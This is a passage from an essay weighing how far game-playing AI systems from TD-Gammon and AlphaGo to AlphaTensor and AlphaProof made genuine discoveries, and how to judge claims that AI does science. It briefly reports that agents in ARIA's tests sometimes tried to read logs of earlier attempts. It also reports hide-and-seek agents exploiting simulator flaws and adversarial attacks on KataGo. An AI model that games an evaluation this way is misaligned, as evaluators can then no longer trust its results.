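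A pass would be P-creative but not H-creative, since physicists already have the theory. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes using known breakthroughs in this way to assess AI. Examiners would know what a correct answer looks like, but they might accidentally reveal it. The training data might include a few pages written after 1911, or the question might contain part of the answer. For example, an examiner who asks for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity has already told the system which problem to work on.

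*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes an attempt to test AI on problems it can't solve by recalling its training. The AI has to work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds.

An invented game can't be checked against a known answer. One could let programs learn the game by self-play and see how long they kept improving, but a game can be difficult without being elegant. People have played Go for about 3,000 years and are still learning how deep it is.

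### A new Go opening under each test

Go players study joseki, which are opening sequences that they consider balanced for both sides. They also have a proverb that the second line from the edge of the board is "the route to defeat". But according to Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, players now credit AlphaGo with a joseki called the giant crawl, which consists of playing on that line repeatedly. The tests give quite different verdicts on it:

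| Test | Verdict on the giant crawl | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Novel and learnable for a strong player, as part of a series of new strategies | Who is watching |
| Boden | Creative, but people disagree about which kind | What the conceptual space is |
| Chollet | Evidence of skill, not of intelligence | How much practice it took, and whether the skill carries over |
| Inventing a game | Fail | Who made the rules |
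| Deriving relativity | No direct verdict, but Go could have an equivalent test | What the system knew beforehand |

Researchers disagree about which of Boden's categories fits AlphaGo's creativity. Genewein and colleagues classify Move 37 as exploratory, and so does *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), because the move was new but followed the rules of Go. The giant crawl would be exploratory for the same reason. Halina, a philosopher of science, argues that AlphaGo's creativity was transformational. She uses another of Boden's definitions, in which a conceptual space is a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values. By this definition, AlphaGo changed the space because it changed how professionals think about Go.

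Boden's example partly supports Halina. Kekulé's ring broke an assumption that chemists had made rather than a law of nature, just as the giant crawl broke a proverb rather than a rule. But Kekulé knew the assumption and dropped it, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and so would have had no proverb to drop. The original AlphaGo is less clear-cut because it first learned to predict experts' moves. Its network presumably started with something like their habits, some of which self-play then removed.

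AlphaGo seems to have had a transformational effect on players but used an exploratory method. The method matters more for predicting what similar systems will do in science. Halina also concludes that AlphaGo lacks the general understanding that people and some animals use to solve new problems. Tibetan Go, for instance, gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners. People who know ordinary Go can usually adapt to such variants, but AlphaGo can't.

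A Go version of the relativity test would hide all games played after a certain date and check whether a program finds the openings people later invented. AlphaGo Zero passed a stricter version. It had seen no human games, yet Silver recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it discovered human joseki during training. So a lack of human knowledge does not always prevent rediscovery. But AlphaGo Zero received the result of every game, whereas a system working from the physics of 1911 would have to judge most of its ideas without such feedback.

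### How far one move should change expectations

Whichever label the opening deserves, people still need to decide how much it should change their expectations about science. A simple calculation can help. Consider three hypotheses:

- I: machines only imitate what people have already done.
- S: machines can make discoveries, but only where someone supplies a score and a simulator.
- G: machines can make discoveries anywhere, including in open fields.

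Suppose someone starts by giving these hypotheses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. They then see a program make a strong move that surprises every expert. If machines only imitate, this is improbable, say 0.1, though it could happen by luck. Under S and G alike it is to be expected, say with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule is to multiply each starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

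| | I | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the surprising move | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product (total 0.58) | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Probability after the move | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend much on them. G rises from 0.20 to 0.31, so someone who became more hopeful about science after Move 37 was not irrational. But all of that increase comes from I, and S remains twice as probable as G.

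More moves of the same kind would not help. If game-playing programs surprised experts a thousand times, the value of I would fall towards zero and G would approach one third without passing it.

Someone who shares Hassabis's view could object that a method able to make discoveries anywhere should also be somewhat better at games. But if the move has probability 0.85 under S and 0.95 under G, then G ends at only 0.33 instead of 0.31. A game result would strongly favour G only if it were improbable under S. MuZero is a partial example. It planned with a learned model, which counts against the idea that machines always need a ready-made simulator for planning, but it still practised in an exact simulator and received a score.

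A discovery in a field without a score would be much stronger evidence. Suppose it has probability 0.1 under both I and S, and 0.6 under G. If it came after the surprising move, the probability of G would rise from 0.31 to about 0.73, with S at 0.24 and I at 0.03. A serious attempt at such a discovery that failed would count against G. If that failure had probability 0.9 under I and S but 0.4 under G, the probability of G would fall from 0.31 to about 0.17.

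### Questions for the evidence

These calculations suggest four questions to ask about any reported discovery.

1. How new was the finding? A language model that produces a known result may have read it somewhere, which is just what I predicts. A rediscovery by AlphaGo Zero counts against I because the program had no human games to copy. Developers also have to check for accidental help. In early runs of ARIA's tests, agents sometimes tried to read logs of previous attempts.
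2. Who supplied the goal and the check? The answer separates S from G. Of Byrnes's three ingredients, selection is the easiest for people to provide without mentioning it. If a scientist picked out the good idea, the result might have probability 0.5 under S, not 0.1, and G would then rise only from 0.31 to 0.37.
3. Did the same method produce it? The inference from games is about trial and error guided by reward. If a language model found a cure by connecting two papers, that would be wonderful, and it would count against I, but it would say little about whether AlphaGo's method works in medicine.
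4. Did it carry over? A system may succeed once because its developers spent months fitting it to one problem. If what it learned there also helps with the next problem, and it needs less practice, this is evidence of the efficiency that Chollet has in mind.

Selective reporting can distort the answers to all of these. Suppose a company tries its system on 100 open problems, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success under S and a 10% chance under G. Success on one problem chosen in advance would be five times as probable under G as under S. But if the company announces only that its system has solved an open problem, readers learn only that at least one attempt worked, which has an 87% chance under S and a nearly 100% chance under G. The announcement therefore hardly favours G. A full list of results would be far more useful, since the expected number of successes is 2 under S and 10 under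 G.

Something similar happens when developers run a system several times on one problem. ARIA (2026) reports the best of three runs in each world for one benchmark, and uses 50 attempts for another so that the results also include failures. A system that succeeds in 30% of its runs would succeed at least once in three runs about 66% of the time. The right figure to quote depends on whether a user could tell which run had worked.

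Selection can also hide the role of human judgment. If a system writes a thousand hypotheses and a scientist publishes the best one, readers may think the system found a good idea without anyone scoring its output, when the scientist did the scoring. Reports of transfer are also selective if they leave out the tasks on which earlier training made no difference. Claims of novelty tend to weaken with time, because a striking result gets attention at once, while it may take months for someone to find the old paper that already contained it.

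Critics can be selective too. If they collect only the failures of AI scientists, or keep quoting tests of superseded models, they will make G look less probable than it is.

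## What game-playing systems discovered, and how new it was

### Backgammon's opening moves

Backgammon shows how long it can take to check a claim of novelty. In the early 1990s, TD-Gammon learned the game by playing against itself, and experts changed their opening play because of it. Analysis with later programs confirmed only some of what the experts had learned from TD-Gammon.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes how his program worked. A neural network estimated the likely result from any position, and the program made the move that led to the best estimate. After each move, training brought earlier estimates closer to the newest one:

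change in weights = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

Y is the estimate at each step, and ∇Y is the change in the weights that would raise that estimate fastest. The constant α sets the size of the adjustment, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much an error affects earlier estimates. Suppose λ is 0.7 and White's estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.60 in one move. The error is 0.10, and training applies all of it to the 0.50 estimate, 0.07 to the one before and 0.049 to the one before that. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so over many games the network learns which early positions tend to win.

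A backgammon network given only the positions of the checkers played 200,000 games and became about as good as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. The versions that challenged the best human players also used features Tesauro had designed by hand, such as the strength of a blockade. One of them lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

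TD-Gammon's best-known influence was on how people play the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. Players usually use the larger number to bring a checker closer to home, then choose how to play the 1. They can "slot", which leaves a lone checker on a valuable point where the opponent may hit it, or "split" their two rearmost checkers, which is safer. According to Tesauro, nearly all experts had slotted for 30 years. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favoured splitting. A few top players tried splitting and did well, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

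But in splitting, TD-Gammon had revived an older play. Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, recalls that splitting had been the accepted way to play a 2-1 for at least 150 years before the 1970s. Slotting became fashionable when chess players took up backgammon and brought a more strategic style.

Its advice was also partly wrong. The analysis came from rollouts, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. Since the program plays both sides, its own weaknesses can distort the average. Early programs were bad at back games, in which a player who has fallen behind holds points deep in the opponent's territory and waits for a chance to hit, and slotting leads to more of these games. Woolsey (1995) warned in *Opening Rolls* that this might make slotting look worse than it was, and already considered the two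 plays about equal for a 2-1.

As programs got better at back games, their estimates for slotting rose. In 2006, *Rollouts of Opening Moves* tested each play 46,656 times with GNU Backgammon, a much later program. These are the average points won per game:

| Opening roll | Slot | Split | Better play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +0.0088 | +0.0045 | Slot, by 0.0043 |
| 4-1 | −0.0063 | +0.0024 | Split, by 0.0087 |
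| 5-1 | −0.0031 | +0.0056 | Split, by 0.0087 |

Even the larger difference amounts to only one point in about 115 games.

Robertie worked out a reason for the pattern in the programs' numbers and turned it into a rule that other players could use. After a 4-1, the other checker lands on a point from which 30 of the 36 possible next rolls make a good block, so there is little need to take a risk. After a 2-1, the position is more awkward and the risk is worth taking.

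TD-Gammon has a better claim to a discovery in a position from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled 4-4 and made a move that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose a different move, which brought two back checkers to a point that experts had thought second-rate. In its rollout, the gain was nearly a tenth of a point, more than ten times the differences in the table. Many experts decided that they had undervalued that point on the board. The evidence again came from the program's own rollout, but a small bias would not have reversed a gain that large.

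Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's best players, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games for Tesauro. He thought its strength was in vague positions "where judgment, not calculation, is the key". He could still beat it at some technical endings by working them out.

### Move 37

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players usually do this to a stone on the third line from the edge. AlphaGo did it to a stone on the fourth line, which seemed to give Lee Sedol too much territory underneath. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* recounts that Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, thought the move was a transmission error. He wrote afterwards in the American Go E-Journal that it "really took me by surprise". He had found nothing original in AlphaGo's play in the first game, but thought it had played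 unconventionally from the start of the second.

After the match, Google announced that the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo, cites this figure on Google Arts & Culture and concludes that no experienced human would have played the move.

The figure does not show that, because it came from AlphaGo's own prediction of human play. One of the program's networks learned to predict people's moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server (Silver, 2016). Its estimate therefore reflects the kind of player who uses that server, and may be a poor guide to what a top professional would do with plenty of time to think. Lee, a human player, won the fourth game with move 78, for which Google gave the same odds.

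Players also make individually improbable moves fairly often. Suppose that on every turn, 200 of the legal moves each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. A player will choose one of them on 2% of turns, or about twice in a game where each side makes 100 moves. Most of these moves will be mistakes. Move 37 was unusual because it was both improbable and good.

Later programs do not support Hassabis's stronger claim that Move 37 was decisive. David Wu, the main developer of the open-source program KataGo, says that stronger programs' evaluation of the game hardly changes over Move 37 and the next few moves. Lee's reply was fine, and AlphaGo had other moves that were about as good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made another exchange first and then played the same move. The stone turned out to be well placed a hundred moves later, but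 this is often true of the winner's stones.

Wu also reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. This is not directly comparable to AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000, which estimates how likely a person is to play the move, because KataGo's figure estimates how likely its own search is to choose it. It shows, however, that a network can learn to consider such a move without looking ahead. Wu thinks the main difficulty was always judging whether the resulting position will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves, rather than extensive calculation, since the continuations are fairly simple. Professionals in 2016 did not have the intuition to make that judgment.

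Wu sees Move 37 as the same kind of move as the surprising ones that top professionals find, which most strong amateurs would never consider. The move is still good evidence that a program can find strong moves that experts overlook. But his account gives little support for using it, as people often do, as shorthand for an idea that humans could never have had. He thinks several later surprises from Go programs had much more effect on how professionals play.

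### What Go players learned from the programs

The three-three invasion is one of the moves that spread from AlphaGo to professional players. A player with a stone on the star point, four lines from each edge, seems to have a claim to the corner. The opponent can invade at the point three lines from each edge and live there, but professionals used to think this was premature in the opening because it gives the other player a strong wall facing the centre. Some versions of AlphaGo played it in the opening anyway. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that professionals were trying the invasion in tournaments, although nobody fully understood why it worked, and were not yet winning consistently with it. American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2020) reported that another of the program's moves became White's standard reply to a common opening.

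Go players might copy a program's moves without getting any better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) tested whether professionals had improved, using more than 5.8 million moves made between 1950 and 2021. A strong Go program used 58 billion simulated game patterns to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move it would have chosen itself. The researchers rated the human decision higher when the gap was smaller. They also checked whether each move had appeared in the same situation in earlier games.

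Professional players made markedly better moves after superhuman programs arrived. The players also made more novel moves, and novelty became associated with better decisions. This suggests that the programs led people to explore and not just to memorise new openings.

The study compares different periods, however, so it cannot completely separate the effect of AI from other changes in how professionals train. A program also scored the moves, which is less of a problem than it was with TD-Gammon's rollouts because Go programs are now far stronger than any human. But a move copied from a similar program would score highly even if the player did not know how to follow it up, so the results are better evidence of improved moves than of improved understanding.

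Wu thinks new openings matter less than people assume, because a small early advantage is easily lost in the rest of a human game. He guesses that players gain more from a program that quickly and reliably points out their mistakes. The Go teacher Nate Morse gave a similar account when Lantz interviewed him in *go lives* in August 2026. Morse says the real lesson was that a player can break off almost any sequence if a move elsewhere is worth more, though people had expected to copy the programs' new sequences.

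A match in July 2026 shows how much Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, has learned. He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points at the start, and beat KataGo by two games to one. Another leading program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals at that handicap. In the second game, Shin chose a long, complicated opening sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. According to Morse, he had memorised the answers by studying KataGo. He won the third game by 11.5 points, so he gave up only about 7 points of his initial advantage.

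The conditions favoured Shin in other ways. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. According to Morse, KataGo's special settings for handicap games were also turned off. The result shows that a person can use some of what a program found, even against that program, but it does not mean that people have caught up.

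Morse thinks Shin was better than KataGo at reading (working out exact sequences of moves), but KataGo was much better at judging which of the resulting positions was best. Woolsey had described TD-Gammon in nearly the same way three decades earlier. In both games, the programs mainly discovered how to evaluate positions more accurately, and individual moves like Move 37 followed from that.

### AlphaZero's chess and four grandmasters

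This kind of knowledge is hard to put into words. Chess is a good place to try, because people had studied the game with powerful computers for decades before AlphaZero learned it from the rules.

AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’*. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied its games for their book *Game Changer* (2019) and found that it often gave up pawns or pieces for long-term pressure, restricted the opponent's pieces, and pushed the pawn at the edge of the board towards the enemy king.

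Good human players already knew all of these ideas. AlphaZero used them more often, including in positions where others would have thought the sacrifice too risky. It also rediscovered many standard openings. Its style, like the giant crawl in Go, changed how people valued certain plans without changing what the game allows. Its most valuable discoveries may have been about when familiar ideas work.

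In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero's network and teach it to people. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse one that its search had considered. They then looked for a simple combination of the network's internal values that was consistently higher along the chosen line. Each such combination was a candidate concept, but it had no name or explanation.

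The researchers kept a concept only if it was both teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if another network could learn it from example positions and then choose better moves in new ones. It was novel if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did.

Four top grandmasters then solved chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. They sometimes found AlphaZero's plans unnatural or overcomplicated, but could still appreciate the ideas behind them.

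This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from a program even when nobody has written down what it knows. But four players is a very small sample, and no comparison group practised on similar puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles. The novelty test shows only that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of the human games in the comparison. An individual player may have understood it long ago.

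### Tools in hide-and-seek, and speed in video games

In board games, a program can only choose among moves that the rules list. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment gave its agents more freedom. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put two teams in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward while they were all out of sight, and seekers earned it when they could see a hider. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, but got no reward for doing so. Six stages followed:

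| Stage | New behaviour | Games played by then, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter out of boxes and walls | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb over the walls | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps out of reach first | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | 460 million |

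Each behaviour gave the other team a new problem to solve, so the researchers did not have to design a series of harder tasks. This is the experiment's main appeal to people who hope for open-ended discovery. But new behaviours stopped appearing once the hiders had locked everything up, because the world contained nothing else that would help the seekers. The researchers had also supplied all the objects and the ability to lock them. Building shelters and climbing ramps were new to the agents, but people had done both for thousands of years.

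Box riding surprised the researchers, who had not known that their simulator allowed it. An agent on top of a box could push itself as if it were on the ground, and the box moved with it. Nobody could travel this way in a real room. In other versions of the experiment, hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer walls. These were real discoveries about the simulator, much like finding the flaw that might launch porby's robot to the summit.

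StarCraft II and Dota 2, two complex video games, raise a different problem, because a program can win them by being faster or more precise than a person. DeepMind's AlphaStar won its first ten games against professional StarCraft II players, in matches made public in January 2019. Many observers attributed some of these wins to bursts of control too fast and accurate for any person to match. For the final version, DeepMind limited how quickly the program could act and made it use a camera view like a human player's. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues (2019) reported in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this version ranked above 99.8% of active players.

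AlphaStar started by imitating human games, so much of its strategy was familiar. One exception was that it built more workers, the units that gather resources, than professionals thought useful. Its opponents could try this too, because it takes no special speed. A reasonable way to tell a new strategy from a physical advantage is to check whether people still benefit from the idea when they use it at human speed.

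OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, also used a strategy that passes at least the first half of this test. Teams usually give most of the early gold to a few powerful characters, but the program gave a lot of it to the supporting ones. It also had advantages that people could not copy, since it received exact information about the game directly as numbers and its five players coordinated extremely well. Because of these advantages and the small selection of characters allowed in the match, it is hard to say how much of the win came from the strategy.

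### Penrose's chess puzzles

Strong programs can also miss ideas that people find easy. In 2017, the mathematician Roger Penrose devised a chess position in which Black has much stronger pieces, but they are stuck in awkward places. An experienced player can see that White can draw, but powerful chess programs rated the position as clearly better for Black.

Quanta Magazine reports that Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind collected 53 Penrose puzzles and 15 other difficult ones. AlphaZero solved fewer than 4% of the Penrose puzzles and fewer than 12% of the others. When the researchers let it practise from these positions instead of the normal starting position, it solved 96% and 76% respectively. The learning method could therefore handle the puzzles, and AlphaZero had failed at first because its usual games rarely produced similar positions.

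Based on this explanation, the researchers built a team of up to ten AlphaZero players. They rewarded the players for playing differently from one another and trained them on a variety of positions. When the team had to move, another part of the system picked the player that seemed most likely to succeed. The team solved more than half of the Penrose puzzles and twice as many of the other puzzles as AlphaZero had. It also won most of its matches against the original AlphaZero and found some effective new openings.

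The result supports Stanley and Lehman's case for rewarding variety. But the team of players could still test its ideas by whether they led to checkmate, and the researchers chose how to measure variety. Allison Liemhetcharat, a computer scientist at DoorDash who had not worked on the project, thought such a team would reduce the problem of generalisation but not completely solve it. A team also takes much more computing power than a single player.

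Penrose's puzzles are relevant to whether AlphaZero had discovered general principles of chess, because a general principle should still apply when the pieces are in strange places. If the aim is only to win at chess, it is fair to object that the puzzles are contrived and that a player doesn't need to solve them to win real games.

### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

Tesauro had anticipated this kind of weakness in 1995. He thought the dice helped TD-Gammon by forcing it into many different positions. He warned that in a game without dice, a program that learns by playing itself might explore only a narrow part of the game, and could settle on a bad strategy that seemed to work because its opponent never exposed the flaws. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

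Modern Go programs add randomness to their training to avoid this, but it does not fully protect them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) used RL to train an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker.

The attacker's most effective method relied on a basic rule of Go, that a group of connected stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo kept evaluating the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved. A reasonably good human player would have noticed the danger. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the technique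 and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. The technique also worked against some other Go programs that had learned by self-play, which suggests that the weakness was not just an accident of KataGo's training.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this type. Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One alternated for several rounds between training a new attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's usual network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the developers' version, 81% against the version trained over several rounds, and 78% against the vision transformer. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring.

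Morse says that by 2026 the most obvious forms of the attack no longer worked on KataGo. He believes many other weaknesses remain, most of them harder for people to understand than the ring. He also thinks developers can train each one away once somebody finds it. Shin Jinseo used no such trick in his match.

KataGo still generalises to many new positions. Nearly every serious game of Go soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, and KataGo evaluates most of these better than any human. But it had learned to recognise safe groups in a way that worked for the shapes that normally came up in its games and could fail for rings. A person who understands capture can apply it to a ring as easily as to any other shape. KataGo's simulator applied the rule of capture perfectly, and the error was in the network's evaluations, which guide the search.

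This matters for science because researchers often want to know about things unlike anything they have tried. A system that evaluates ordinary alloys very well might be badly wrong about an unusual one, with just as much confidence. Researchers would first have to notice the error, and they could not run millions of extra trials to correct it.

The attacker's strategy is also an RL discovery, and arguably a more surprising one than Move 37. Top players had studied and played against superhuman programs for years without finding a reliable way to beat them. The attacker found one by trial and error, and people could then understand and use it. The attacker had a fixed opponent to practise against and a clear result after every game.

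## From games to proofs and algorithms: fields with an automatic check

A system like AlphaGo Zero can also practise on problems outside games if a computer can score each attempt, for example by counting the steps in an algorithm, timing a program or checking a proof. DeepMind has built several such systems since 2022, and they have made new discoveries. In 2026, AI also settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, though mostly through language models whose developers have said very little about how they trained them.

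### Matrix multiplication as a game for one player

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Computers constantly multiply matrices, for instance to draw graphics or run neural networks. The schoolbook method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs some extra additions. The saving grows with size, because one can cut a large matrix into four blocks and treat the blocks as numbers, and multiplying two large blocks takes far longer than adding them. For 4×4 matrices, using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications.

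Fawzi, Balog and colleagues turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a game and built AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero, to play it (*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, 2022).

The position in this game is a tensor, here a three-dimensional grid of numbers. Each entry corresponds to a number a from the first matrix, a number b from the second and a number c in the answer. The entry is 1 if the product ab is one of the terms added to get c, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices the grid has 4 × 4 × 4 entries, and eight of them are 1, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method.

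To make a move, the player chooses three lists of coefficients, u, v and w, and subtracts a simple term from the grid:

new entry (i, j, k) = old entry (i, j, k) − uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ

Each move represents one multiplication. The list u describes how to combine numbers from the first matrix, v does the same for the second, and w shows which parts of the answer the product goes into. Once every entry is 0, the subtracted terms add up to the original grid, so the moves form a correct algorithm. The player loses one point per move. A player who reaches the move limit with nonzero entries left loses more points, based on an estimate of how many more moves it would take to clear them.

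The schoolbook method clears one entry per move and scores −8. Strassen's method scores −7, but it can look worse at first. One of its moves multiplies a₁₁ + a₂₂ by b₁₁ + b₂₂ and adds the product to c₁₁ and c₂₂. Opening with this move clears two of the eight 1s but puts −1 in six places that held 0, leaving 12 entries to clear. The remaining six moves clear them all. A player who judged positions by counting the entries left would reject this opening, so AlphaTensor needed a better value estimate, which it learned from finished games.

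Most of the interesting cases have more than 10¹² possible moves, compared with a few hundred in Go, so the search looks only at a sample that the network proposes. AlphaTensor also has no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level. Fawzi and colleagues partly made up for this by generating practice problems. Breaking a tensor into simple terms is hard, but adding random simple terms together is easy, so they could produce any number of tensors with known solutions. The network learned to imitate these solutions while also learning from its own games, and the mixture worked much better than either method alone. AlphaTensor therefore did not rely on RL alone, although the solutions it imitated came from a random generator rather than from people.

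AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and then found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. The new method works only in Z₂, an arithmetic used in computer science where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Nobody had beaten 49 multiplications in Z₂ since 1969. The saving is 4% for a 4×4 matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, applying the method recursively at six levels increases the saving to 1 − (47/49)⁶, or about 22%.

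For 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor only matched the known 49 multiplications, but it found more than 14,000 different ways to reach that number, while people had known only Strassen's. It set records for ordinary numbers at other sizes, such as multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 76 multiplications, down from 80.

Some of AlphaTensor's records were soon broken. It had reduced the number of multiplications needed for 5×5 matrices in Z₂ from 98 to 96. Within days of publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95 by transforming AlphaTensor's solution step by step until one multiplication became unnecessary. AlphaTensor's result was still novel and others could build on it, but the program had missed an improvement that a simpler search could find from the same solution.

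Communications of the ACM described the results as "more theoretical than practical" at that stage. Fawzi and colleagues also tried basing the reward on an algorithm's running time on a particular chip. AlphaTensor then found some algorithms that multiplied large matrices faster than human-designed ones on the same chip.

### AlphaDev and a single instruction

In *Faster Sorting Algorithms Discovered Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used a similar method to write short sorting programs. Their system, AlphaDev, built a program one processor instruction at a time. After adding each instruction, it ran the unfinished program on test inputs and received a reward based on how well the program sorted them and how short or fast the program was.

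AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers used 17 instructions, one fewer than the existing version. The old program computed the smallest of A, B and C after it had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so comparing A with B was enough. For five numbers, AlphaDev saved four instructions out of 46. Developers added its routines to a widely used C++ library. DeepMind reported that the routines sorted some very short lists up to 70% faster, but lists of more than 250,000 items only about 1.7% faster.

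Other programmers soon questioned how hard the discovery had been. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos gave the original code to GPT-4, a general language model, and it suggested removing the same instruction. Cassio Neri then published a program for sorting three numbers that was both shorter and faster than AlphaDev's. AlphaDev's program was better than the one in the library, as its score indicated, but the score did not measure how hard people had already tried to improve the library. They had probably put far less effort into this than into Strassen's problem.

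### AlphaProof's practice problems

AlphaProof, which Hassabis considers AlphaGo's closest descendant, treats each proof as a game. After each step, Lean computes what remains to be proved. As in AlphaTensor, each step subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Olympiad-level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

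The network first learned from human work, starting with a large amount of code and mathematical text and then moving to proofs written in Lean. It then needed problems to practise on, including easier ones, because an untrained prover facing only hard conjectures would almost never earn a reward. The researchers collected about a million problems in ordinary language, and another model translated them into roughly 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem could usually still be used for practice. With so many problems of different difficulty, some were usually just within AlphaProof's reach, much as AlphaGo Zero had faced an opponent of equal strength.

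For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning during the test by generating many variations of each problem and practising on them to prepare for the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, far longer than contestants have.

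Olympiad problems have known answers, so these proofs established no new results. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for May, 2026*, reports that a later version, AlphaProof Nexus, produced new ones in May 2026, when it settled nine questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with proofs in Lean. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but someone still has to search the literature to find out whether it is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that were already in print. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the list of these problems, had marked those ten as open only because he did not know of the papers.

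### Search without learning, and learning without search

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps a collection of computer programs. Language models from the Gemini family propose changes to them, a computer runs and scores the new programs, and the better ones become the starting point for further changes. This closely resembles the evolution in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, except that the changes come from a language model instead of being random. AlphaEvolve does not train the models further as it searches, so the search itself is not RL, although RL may have helped to train Gemini.

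Hassabis says that AlphaEvolve had its own Move 37 moment when it found a new way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Unlike AlphaTensor's method, which uses 47, it works for complex numbers, which include the real numbers. DeepMind presented it as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. Critics pointed out that Abraham Waksman had published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970. But Waksman's method requires ab to equal ba, which is generally false for matrices, so it can't be applied to blocks to speed up larger multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method was new for that purpose. Jean-Guillaume Dumas and two colleagues soon found a version that did not need complex numbers.

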